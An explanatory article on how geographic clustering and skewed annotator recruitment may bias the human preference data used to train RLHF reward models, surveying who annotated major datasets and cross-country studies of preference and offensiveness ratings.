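# Spatial autocorrelation and sampling bias in human preference data for reward models

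## What do spatial autocorrelation and sampling bias mean for a reward model?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers of an AI system, such as a chatbot, by how much it predicts people would like them. Developers train it on preference data, which record the answer a person preferred among two or more answers to the same prompt. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare the answers are called annotators. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that annotators for the most popular chatbots belong to professional workforces. Companies recruit these workforces far more in some places than in others.

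That matters if people in different places prefer different answers. Sampling bias is the systematic error that arises when the people sampled differ from the people of interest in the thing being measured. Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have more similar (or more different) values than chance would give. The two ideas overlap less than one might expect.

There is little direct evidence on how spatial autocorrelation and sampling bias combine in reward models. No published study appears to have measured spatial autocorrelation in a preference dataset used to train a reward model. The closest work is *Graph-Preference Learning*, a 2026 conference paper about annotators connected by social, institutional, geographic or platform networks. It shows that standard training can learn the preferences of the best-connected groups instead of those of the intended population,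 and it proposes a correction that changes how much each annotator's feedback counts. The experiments used simulated networks and some language-model preference data.

Other researchers have studied parts of the question separately. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) compared annotators in Europe, Africa and Southeast Asia. Those in Europe distinguished most clearly between an image that resembles a reference photograph and an image that looks appealing, and those in Southeast Asia distinguished least clearly. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) measured a bias in reward models against African American Language, and lists annotators who do not resemble the users as one possible source of such biases. *Urban Visual Appeal According to ChatGPT* (2024) found positive spatial autocorrelation in ratings by residents, non-residents and GPT-4. But it mapped the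 city scenes being rated, not the raters' homes, and the ratings were not used to train a reward model.

Secrecy is one reason for the gap. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Much of what follows therefore applies established statistics to a new setting, and the size of the effects in real preference data is mostly unknown.

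### From comparisons to scores

Training rests on a simple assumption about how people choose. Each answer has a hidden score, and the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. The usual version is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

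Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so we can learn only the differences between scores from comparisons.

Developers often build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text, removing its last layer and attaching a component that outputs a single number (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They then adjust the parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which in practice means minimising a loss that equals −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) for each comparison. The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the preferred answer 2 points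 higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores it 2 points lower.

Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair and 75 choose the first answer. The average loss is smallest when the model predicts exactly 0.75, which requires the first answer's score to lead by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. A real network fits many pairs at once and reaches such values only roughly. The model learns the share of the annotator pool that preferred the first answer and stores it as the gap between the two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that skips the separate reward model and applies the same Bradley-Terry loss directly to the chatbot.

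The formula has no term for the annotator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the formula assumes, among other things, that preferences are independent across pairs with no annotator effects, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Liu and colleagues describe a shared mechanism, in which the basic model treats every annotator as a draw from the same preferences, whoever and wherever they are. If annotators differ, the fitted scores describe the particular mixture of people who did the work. A systematic tilt in the reward is then "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution", in the words of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

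### Whom should the scores represent?

Whether such a footprint is a fault depends on the target population, the people whose preferences the reward model is supposed to represent. Developers rarely specify this population at the start of a project. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) finds that technical reports often give only some of the reasons for choosing annotators, or none, and distinguishes several roles annotators might have.

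Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. The target population is then the design team, and a pool recruited entirely in one city is fine if it imitates the team well. Annotators may instead supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a matter of fact, they should be chosen for expertise rather than representativeness. If it concerns what a community finds offensive, the pool should resemble the community, as in an opinion poll, unless its members are good judges of what other people think. Finally, annotators may have a kind of authority, like a small legislature, but on Coyne's account only if their selection is random or representative.

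A regional skew is a serious problem when annotators are used to measure a population's views or to decide on its behalf, but it may not matter when they stand in for the designers. The annotators' role also affects quality control. Vendors can check annotators by how often they agree with one another, which makes sense if there is one right answer. Coyne points out that this check is out of place when the aim is to record a population's varied preferences. It could also make a regional skew worse, because if the regions differ, dropping annotators who often disagree with the rest would tend to remove people from regions that already had few annotators.

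Sampling bias arises only when some groups are over-represented in the pool relative to the target population and those groups' preferences differ from everyone else's. A pool that comes mostly from one country produces no bias on questions where that country's residents answer as everyone else does. On questions where they differ, collecting more comparisons from the same pool doesn't help, because the estimate converges on the wrong value. Survey researchers usually respond by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups.

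Even with a perfect sample, developers must choose what to estimate. Liu and colleagues mention an average over everyone, separate values for subgroups, personalised values and a robust aggregate as possible aims. If 55% of a population prefers one style of answer, a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will disappoint the other 45% every time, however carefully its developers sampled. In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for policies that reflect opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. This aggregation problem is separate from sampling bias, but a skewed pool can make it worse because the majority in the pool may not be the majority in the population.

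### What nearness adds

Spatial autocorrelation describes how values are arranged on a map. The geographer Waldo Tobler gave the classic statement of the idea in 1970, that all things are related but nearby things are more closely related. Autocorrelation is positive when neighbouring places have similar values and negative when they differ more than chance would produce, as the squares of a chessboard do. *Global Measures of Spatial Association* (Wu and Kemp, 2019) explains that measuring it requires a spatial weights matrix, which is a table of which places count as neighbours and how strongly, and a measure of how alike the neighbours' values are. The standard summary is Moran's I, a single number for the whole map that is positive when neighbours are alike and near zero when position makes no difference.

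One reason to check for spatial autocorrelation is that ordinary statistical tests can give misleading results when the values on a map are clustered. Arthur (2024), in *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data*, examines a famous dataset on the departments of France in the 1820s and 1830s. Literacy and desertion both cluster strongly, and the correlation between them is 0.41. A test that shuffles the values at random among the departments gives a p-value below 0.001, which makes the correlation look almost impossible to get by chance. But random shuffling also destroys the clustering. When Arthur allowed only rearrangements that kept each map about as clustered as the original, the p-value rose to 0.106, because two clustered maps resemble each other by chance fairly often. Anyone who compares a map of preferences about AI answers with a map of income or religion faces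 the same problem.

The textbook chapter *Spatial Autocorrelation* distinguishes a broad trend across a map, such as a steady rise from north to south, from any resemblance between neighbours that remains after an analyst removes the trend. Moran's I, computed on the raw values, responds to both. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether regional preferences have a geographic pattern, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to explain the pattern.

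The definition of spatial autocorrelation doesn't involve sampling, so even a complete census of preferences, which has no sampling bias, could show strong spatial autocorrelation. If the regions have equal populations, shuffling their values around the map could change the autocorrelation substantially without changing the population average.

### Concentration, similarity and shared errors

Three facts about a pool of annotators are easy to run together, since all of them involve people in the same place.

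Recruitment may concentrate annotators in a few places. A map of annotator counts may then be clustered, but it contains no information about what anyone prefers.

Preferences may be similar in nearby places. Any such similarity is a property of the population, not of how annotators are recruited, and it causes no bias in an annotator pool that matches the population region by region. But it affects what an uneven pool leaves out. If preferences vary smoothly across the map, a pool that misses one region loses fairly little when it covers the regions on either side, but a pool that misses a whole block of adjoining regions can lose an entire body of opinion.

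Annotators who work together may also share errors. If a supervisor tells the staff of one office to reject anything that sounds evasive, their choices will agree with each other more closely than those of people living nearby would, because the staff are following the same instruction. Such errors don't necessarily follow geography. Two offices on different continents may use the same instruction sheet, while two vendors on the same street may use different ones.

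Shared errors can shift the overall preference in the data and make the estimate of that preference less certain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) separate these two harms in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Their own concern is that stressful working conditions may change what annotators reward. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of all comparisons come from people working under such conditions, and that the conditions raise the probability of one choice by 15 percentage points. The overall preference then moves by 3 points, whether or not the annotators' errors are correlated. Correlation makes the estimate less certain because the data contain less independent information than the number of comparisons suggests. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF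 annotators, which is the share of total variance that lies between groups, such as work sites, rather than within them.

Spatial autocorrelation and sampling bias can be very hard to tell apart in a finished dataset. If 70% of the comparisons from some region favour direct answers, the residents may like direct answers, or the region's one office may have trained its staff to choose them. More comparisons from that office cannot show which explanation is right, but comparisons from a second vendor in the same region might, or a survey of residents who have never worked as annotators.

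### Six regions in a row

An invented example illustrates these distinctions with numbers. Six regions, A to F, lie in a row, and only adjacent regions count as neighbours. The regions have equal populations, and the target population is all their residents, weighted equally. All annotators see the same prompt and the same two answers, one direct and one hedged. The regions differ in the share of residents who prefer the direct answer and in the number of annotators they supply.

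| Region | Share of population | Share preferring the direct answer | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 0.70 | 400 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.68 | 300 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.62 | 150 |
| D | 1/6 | 0.48 | 80 |
| E | 1/6 | 0.42 | 50 |
| F | 1/6 | 0.40 | 20 |
| All | 1 | 0.55 | 1,000 |

Because the regions have equal populations, the population share is the plain average of the six regional shares, 0.55. Each annotator makes one comparison. To begin with, annotators choose independently, each as a randomly picked resident of their region would, so there are no shared errors. The other two features are both present. Preferences change gradually along the row, with the biggest step (14 percentage points) between C and D. Recruitment falls in the same direction. A and B have a third of the people and 700 of the 1,000 annotators, while D, E and F have half the people and 150 annotators.

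## Where do the people who supply preference data live?

Outsiders can rarely fill in the annotator column of such a table for a real dataset. Some projects publish the share of annotators in each country, while others publish only a hiring rule or the results of a small survey. Five projects have published enough to compare: OpenAI's InstructGPT, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the academic dataset PRISM, Meta's Community Alignment and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. Annotator pools have become more international since 2022, but people in the United States, Britain and Canada still make up most of the pool for general English-language data. None of the five appears to publish locations more precise than a country.

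### Who annotated the main datasets

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, on data from about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the model, reports a demographic survey that only 19 people answered, of whom about four were Filipino (22%), four Bangladeshi (22%) and three American (17%). OpenAI's earlier work on summarising text also relied on a small team, whose members were "more likely to be White and American", according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

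Anthropic recruited annotators for HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") mainly in the United States. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe inviting US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and hiring others through the freelancing site Upwork. A comparison table in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists 115 annotators, but that counts only the general workers who answered a demographics survey. Another 28 people from a smaller group of regular workers also answered it. These counts reveal little about whose preferences the data contain, because roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data when Anthropic first checked. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a similar concentration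 in a related Anthropic project, where about 50 of some 300 US-based workers made around 80% of the attempts to provoke harmful answers.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to widen the pool of people who supply preference data. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, they recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, and 48% lived in the United States or Britain. None reported living in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, the six most populous countries other than the United States.

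Community Alignment covers fewer countries than PRISM, but in more depth. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. The dataset gives India and Brazil more weight than PRISM does, but it has no annotators from Africa, East Asia or the Middle East.

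The pool of annotators for NVIDIA's datasets has changed quickly. About 200 US-based annotators worked on *HelpSteer* (2023) and about 1,000 on *HelpSteer2* (2024). Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed more than 6,400 annotators for the third version, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports 77 countries and regions, while slides by Wang and colleagues report more than 80. The paper's table lists 77 country codes, but Britain and Greece each appear under two codes, so the true number is at most 75.

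The number of countries matters less than the shares, which differ greatly between the four parts of the dataset:

| Part of HelpSteer3 | Samples | Largest shares of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | US 57.3%, Britain 16.9%, Canada 10.8%, Australia 3.3% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | US 58.9%, Britain 17.0%, Canada 10.2%, Australia and Mexico 3.1% each |
| Code | 8,857 | US 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4%, Canada 6.8% |
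| Multilingual | 8,063 | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0%, US 5.6% |

Three countries supply 85% of the annotators for the general part, which most resembles everyday chatbot use. South Africa is the only sub-Saharan country in that part, with 0.1% of the annotators. If everyone within each part had done the same amount of work, annotators in the United States would have supplied about 40% of the judgements in the whole dataset. But annotators may do very different amounts of work, as they did in HH-RLHF, so the true share could be well above or below 40%.

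### How recruitment produces the skew

Much of the skew exists before a project chooses anyone, because it can only recruit people who have joined the platform. Kirk and colleagues report that Prolific had 111,572 workers fluent in English, of whom 34.2% were in the United States and 33.5% in Britain. The team also wanted people born in the country where they lived, to avoid sampling mostly expatriates. That left 100,585 workers. All 6,584 of those in Africa were in South Africa, so no quota could have produced a Kenyan or an Egyptian sample from this pool.

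The researchers set up 33 separate studies, nearly all for single countries, and divided the places so that each world region would have a similar number of participants. These quotas reduced the dominance of the largest national pools but created new imbalances between countries. New Zealand had 389 eligible workers and supplied 77 participants, or about one in five. Portugal had 3,284 eligible workers and supplied 7, or about one in 470, because many European countries shared one region's places. The number of participants from a country therefore reflects the quota and is a poor guide to the country's population or even its share of the platform.

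For the United States and Britain, the team used Prolific's representative samples, which match simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. They are not matched on location within the country, so a sample could meet all three targets while drawing most of its members from a few large cities.

Language requirements also narrow the pool. PRISM required fluent English, and Wang and colleagues told annotators to skip tasks that were substantially in another language, except in the multilingual part. Collecting data in more languages helps, but an annotator's language isn't enough to tell where they live. About 6% of the multilingual samples are in Russian, yet the list of annotator locations doesn't include Russia, so people living in other countries must have judged those answers. Their preferences may differ from those of people in Russia.

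Pay affects who joins and how much work each person does. Bai and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task and Upwork workers by the hour. Among their regular workers, the two groups were similar in size, but the Mechanical Turk group usually supplied 80–85% of each week's comparisons. According to the paper, these workers chose to do more and had an incentive to finish conversations quickly. If two regions had different payment schemes, the same imbalance could arise between them, and a count of annotators would not reveal it.

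Pay can also vary by place. PRISM paid everyone £9 an hour. Scale AI considers regional living costs when setting pay, and the annotators for Community Alignment earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. A flat rate would probably attract relatively more people in cheaper countries, and adjusting it for local costs would probably weaken that effect. None of these projects appears to have measured how much its pay scale affected where its annotators came from.

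Vendors look for skills as well as willingness to work. Scale AI required relevant degrees for the science and mathematics part of HelpSteer3 and software engineering experience for the code part. The code pool draws much more heavily on India and Egypt than the general pool, probably because that is where Scale AI could find programmers at the rates it offered. Annotators' locations therefore vary with the type of task.

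In HelpSteer3, the vendor also varies with location. The company Translated managed the multilingual annotators, and Scale AI managed everyone else. The multilingual annotators gave milder judgements, more often calling one answer only slightly better than the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to make stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced answers closer in quality. Comparing annotators in East Asia with those in North America would therefore also mean comparing two vendors and two sets of prompts.

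Finally, quality control can remove whole regions. Bai and colleagues tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce and found the data "considerably lower" in quality, but they relied on spot-checks and say they did not study this systematically. They mainly checked how well people wrote and how varied their conversations were. In an English-language task, these criteria could favour native speakers even if others were just as good at choosing between answers.

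For each HelpSteer3 sample, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the sample if even those three were far apart. This kind of agreement check can remove careless work, but it can also remove the views of people in regions with few annotators.

Annotators may also learn to hide their disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025. It describes workers who suppress their own views because a platform may refuse to pay for answers that depart from the instructions, and who adopt what they take to be the client's Western norms. To the extent that this happens, hiring in more countries diversifies annotators' locations more than their recorded preferences. The review covers annotation in general, so it doesn't establish how common this is among people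 who compare chatbot answers.

### Birthplace, residence and workplace

"Location" can mean where an annotator was born, where they live or where they work. The five projects report different things:

| Dataset | What it reports | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Nationality | Survey respondents as a group |
| HH-RLHF | US base, as a condition for Mechanical Turk workers | The Mechanical Turk pool as a group |
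| PRISM | Country of birth and country of residence | Each participant |
| Community Alignment | One of five countries | Each annotator |
| HelpSteer3 | "Geographic location", without a definition | Each part of the dataset as a group |

Nationality is easy to confuse with country of residence. Kirk and colleagues compare PRISM with earlier projects in a table of countries of residence, but their figures for InstructGPT are nationalities from OpenAI's survey. A Filipino contractor might have been living in Manila or in California, and we can't tell which from the survey.

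PRISM shows how much the choice between birthplace and residence can matter. The researchers had screened for people who lived in their country of birth, but 179 participants (12%) gave different countries in the project's own survey. The paper's regional analyses group people by birthplace. Its Asian group, which excludes the Middle East, has 60 people, but only 18 participants lived in Asia (11 in Japan and 7 in South Korea), so most of the group lived elsewhere. Grouping by birthplace may be sensible for studying cultural background, but it would put most of this group in the wrong place in a study of whether people who live near each other have similar preferences.

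PRISM's regional labels can also mislead because some groups come almost entirely from one or two countries. Of the 50 people in the Middle East group, 47 (94%) were born in Israel, so a result for "the Middle East" is mostly a result for Israelis who were fluent in English and had joined Prolific. All 50 people in the group for North America outside the United States were born in Canada. Mexico and Chile account for 132 of the 146 people in the group for Latin America and the Caribbean. Kirk and colleagues warn against treating such groups as cultures.

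None of the five projects appears to report where its annotators worked. People who work from home work where they live, but for those in a vendor's office, workplace and residence are separate facts, and the workplace is needed to detect instructions shared by a supervisor. The vendor's name would be a partial substitute. In HelpSteer3, readers can infer it from the part of the dataset a sample belongs to.

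No public preference dataset appears to record an annotator's state, city or district, either. The closest is a separate survey that Zhang and colleagues commissioned from the polling company YouGov, in which 15,000 people in the same five countries chose among prepared chatbot answers. YouGov matched each national sample to the population by region (such as US states), age, gender and education. But the survey was meant to measure how varied people's preferences are, and the preference dataset itself has subsets balanced only on age, gender and ethnicity.

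Without locations below country level, existing data can't be used to test whether preferences cluster within India or the United States. Countries can be compared with each other, but many are missing from the data. France and Italy are the only neighbours among the five countries in Community Alignment, unless one counts Brazil's border with French Guiana. PRISM has more neighbouring countries in Europe, but many have fewer than 20 participants, so their averages would vary a good deal by chance alone.

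Publishing finer locations, such as towns, would make participants easier to identify. PRISM already links each participant's answers to a detailed profile and to conversations about subjects such as religion and abortion, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that someone might identify participants despite the precautions. Publishing broad regions, or only regional totals, would be safer and would still allow some spatial analysis.

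### What developers disclose, and how much AI has taken over

The datasets above are more open than the ones behind most commercial chatbots. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The developers mostly explained how they collected comparisons, such as what annotators saw and what they had to choose between. They disclosed much less about how they selected and trained annotators, or how the annotators' backgrounds might have influenced the data. Chalkidis also found that recent documents contain less about human feedback than earlier ones. Small teams from 2022 are therefore better documented than the much larger workforces behind current models, and we can't safely assume that the newer pools resemble them.

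Human preferences can also come from chatbot users. Lambert notes that chatbot applications often ask users to choose between two answers during ordinary use. Some companies may train on these choices, and others may use them only for evaluation. When companies train on them, it matters where the users who respond live, as well as where the paid annotators live.

Many developers now also use AI feedback, in which a language model picks the better answer instead of a person. Wang and colleagues compare nine public preference datasets released between 2022 and 2025. Humans annotated five of them, GPT-4 annotated two, and the other two combine human and AI judgements. Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on model-generated data. But AI has not replaced human annotators. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having access to the strongest models, according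 to Wang and colleagues. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

Some work falls between the two. Munir and colleagues describe a shift towards systems in which a model proposes a label and a person checks it, and warn that people tend to anchor on the model's suggestion. The record might then list an annotator in Nairobi even though the model largely determined the answer.

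Using an AI judge instead of human annotators doesn't necessarily remove a regional skew from preference data. The judge may have learned its preferences partly from earlier human annotators, and can pass them on to any reward model trained on its judgements. Tracing the skew would then require knowing who annotated the judge's training data, which its developer may not have disclosed.

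## Do preferences about AI answers differ by region?

People in different countries judge AI answers and online comments differently, but the gap between countries is usually much smaller than the disagreement within each one. The gap also depends heavily on the subject. Requests for everyday advice show little sign of a divide in values, while comments about religion, gender or ethnic groups show a clearer one.

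A geographically skewed pool of annotators can bias preference data even when people within each country disagree. Suppose 60% of people in one country prefer an answer, and 50% in another. We could predict little about a person's choice from where they live, but a pool recruited entirely in the first country would overstate the answer's support in the second by 10 percentage points.

### Everyday prompts in five countries

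The largest direct comparison is the YouGov survey that Zhang and colleagues commissioned, with 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from 60, and chose one of four short answers to each. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as how to get over stage fright or what to buy a five-year-old niece. Meta's Llama model generated all the answers. One was its default answer, and the researchers picked the other three by hand so that two represented opposite values and one balanced them.

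For 70% of the prompts, those values came from two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. An answer at the traditional or survival end scored 0, the balanced answer scored 0.5, and an answer at the opposite end scored 1. Each person's scores were the averages of their choices.

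Score distributions looked similar in all five countries. In each, scores clustered around the balanced position, but every combination of the two scales included a substantial share of people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scales do not explain variation between countries on these prompts. The same scales separate countries well in the World Values Survey, but that survey asks about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride. The researchers suspect that their own prompts were too mundane to bring out such differences.

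The spread within each country probably overstates how much people's values differ. The main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the default answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. An American saw about 14 relevant prompts, so only five or six would count, or about three for each scale if the prompts were evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.24 over three choices, so scores would vary widely even if everyone had the same tastes. The evidence that countries are similar is stronger, because each national average is based on thousands of people.

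The survey's clearest national difference is in the choices left out of that analysis. The default answer won 61% of choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Careless clicking would pull these figures towards 25%, but roughly 70% of Indian choices would have to be careless to explain the whole gap between India and the United States. Translation could also explain some of the difference, since Americans read the English originals, while the French, Italian and Brazilian participants read professional translations and half of the Indian participants read Hindi. Or Indian participants may really have liked the default answer less, because it usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values.

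Even in India, people chose the default more often than the other three answers, which averaged about 22%. A reward model trained on either country's choices might rank the default first on many prompts, but one trained on the American data would score it much further ahead of the others.

### Chatbot rankings by region

Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four of 21 language models. To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues counted how often each one beat each of the others. They then imagined a group that repeatedly compares its current model with a randomly chosen challenger, and switches with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the group would spend with it in the long run.

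Some models' ranks changed a lot when the researchers recalculated the ranking for a single region. Google's PaLM 2 fell 4 places among participants from the United States. A small Llama model fell 7 places in Asia, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, rose 7 in Africa.

The shift in Asia could easily be noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, support was spread fairly evenly across the top ten models, so small changes could reorder them. Such a sample had only about 14 comparisons per pair of models, versus 168 in the full analysis. The Asian group has at most 60 people, which implies about 8 comparisons per pair. The paper also highlights the models that moved furthest, and with 21 models, a few are likely to move far by chance in any small group. The American result involves a smaller shift but a much larger group, so it may be more reliable.

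Differences in what people asked about could also change the rankings. Zephyr 7B, an open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. A model that answers questions about abortion well could therefore rank higher among Americans even if people everywhere judged its answers the same way.

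Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using equal numbers of unguided, values-based and controversial conversations, but this didn't balance the topics within each type. They published a comparison of scores within topics for men and women, but not for regions. They did find that people still disagreed about the answers in some groups of nearly identical prompts, so topic can't explain all the variation between individuals. It is still unclear whether topic explains the variation between regions.

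Measured preferences also depend on which answers people can choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60–80% of cases, a model asked for four answers to an everyday prompt produced none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values. If people in some region would prefer such answers, comparisons among typical chatbot outputs will rarely show it.

### Offensive and hateful language

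Comparing countries with random groups of annotators is a direct way to check whether country matters. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) did this for hate speech, recruiting 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country labelled each of 1,580 online posts as hateful or not, and the majority answer became that country's label.

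All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. That sounds like a deep cultural divide, but majorities of five people are unstable even within one country. To find out how much disagreement chance would produce, the researchers repeatedly drew two random groups of five from the 25 labels for each post, ignoring nationality, and compared the groups' majority labels:

| Groups compared | Posts given the same label |
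|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | 83.7% |
| Two random groups | about 81% |
| Average pair of countries | 78.8% |
| Singapore and South Africa | 74.0% |

Two random groups disagreed on about 19% of posts, and an average pair of countries on about 21%. Nationality therefore added only 2 percentage points of disagreement on average, though it added 7 for the most different pair.

Lee and colleagues report that agreement between Singapore and South Africa is more than eight standard deviations below the average for random groups. This figure probably overstates how certain the result is. The random groups are reshuffled for every post, whereas each country's labels come from the same 200 or so people. A few unusually strict people can therefore affect a country's labels on many posts at once, and reshuffling largely removes this source of variation from the random groups.

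Differences between countries may also reflect how annotators were recruited. Singapore's annotators came from Tictag, the Americans from Mechanical Turk and everyone else from Prolific. Singapore was in both of the pairs with the lowest agreement, so we can't tell from the data whether Singaporeans view hate speech differently or Tictag's workers do. But platform doesn't explain everything, since British and American annotators came from different platforms and still agreed more often than random groups did.

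For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate on a five-point scale how offensive social media comments were. The countries form eight regions, each with at least 500 participants. At least three people in each region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

The researchers divided the agreement among people in a region by their agreement with people elsewhere. A ratio above 1 means that people in the region agree with each other more than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, but 1.00 for the group that includes China and South Korea. Agreement was low everywhere, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 within regions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

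*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) analyses the same ratings and attributes 39.5% of the variance to differences between individuals, 2.9% to differences between countries, and 0.7% to differences between the larger regions. Country and region together account for 3.6% of the variance, which is about a twelfth of all the variance between people.

A small share of variance can still mean a noticeable gap between averages. With a share of 3.6%, the average ratings of two countries in different regions would typically differ by about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual ratings. That gap is too small to predict one person's rating, but large enough to shift the result when all the raters are recruited in one place.

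### Age, education, language and the rating scale

Samples from different countries can also differ in other ways, such as age. In D3CODE, 60% of the participants from sub-Saharan Africa were aged 18 to 30, compared with 31% of those from Oceania, despite quotas meant to limit such imbalances. According to *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, the regional differences remained after separate adjustments for age, gender and socio-economic status. They shrank slightly when participants were given a definition of extremely offensive language, which suggests that they partly reflect different understandings of the term.

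Education is harder to rule out. Lee and colleagues found that hate speech labels differed significantly by education, gender and race as well as by country, but they balanced their samples only on gender. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. In their exploratory regressions, gender, education and cultural region most consistently predicted the values people mentioned, which suggests that region and education each matter to some extent.

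If Indians prefer a different style of answer, an annotator pool without Indians misses that preference whether it comes from culture or from India's younger population. The cause does affect how to correct the bias. Recruiting more young people in the countries already covered would help if age explains the difference, but if the cause is specific to India, only recruiting Indian annotators would help.

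Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported reading and writing English well, and everyone rated the same English comments. This rules out translation as an explanation for differences between countries, but fluent English speakers in Brazil or Egypt are probably more educated and more exposed to foreign media than their compatriots. Differences between national populations could therefore be larger than the study shows.

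In a study by Davani and colleagues, participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2–4% elsewhere. Difficulty with English would probably produce the opposite pattern, so willingness to admit confusion may vary by region. The researchers removed these responses before comparing the regions, as many annotation projects do.

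People in some countries may give higher ratings to everything. *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of chatbots that act like companions, found that Nigerians gave higher ratings than people in the other three countries. But it found no significant difference in how people in the four countries reacted when a chatbot began to behave like a companion. If Nigerian ratings averaged 80 and British ratings averaged 70, people in both countries might still favour the same answers, despite the apparent difference in preferences.

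Reward models are trained on comparisons, so disagreements between countries about particular answers matter more than differences in how people use a rating scale. An annotator who scores everything 10 points higher raises both answers equally and still chooses the same one. Kirk and colleagues found that PRISM's ranking of models stayed the same after they adjusted for each participant's use of the scale. Similarly, part of the 3.6% in the offensiveness data may not carry over to preference data, because a country that rates all comments as more offensive doesn't necessarily rank them differently.

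### Prompts that divide countries

In D3CODE, regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. The standard deviation between regions was 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for a general selection, even though the researchers had filled that selection with comments that earlier annotators had disagreed about. It was only 0.31 for comments chosen because they expressed moral sentiments, so moral language alone doesn't seem to divide regions. Results for individual comments are uncertain, because with only three people per region, one person can change a region's verdict.

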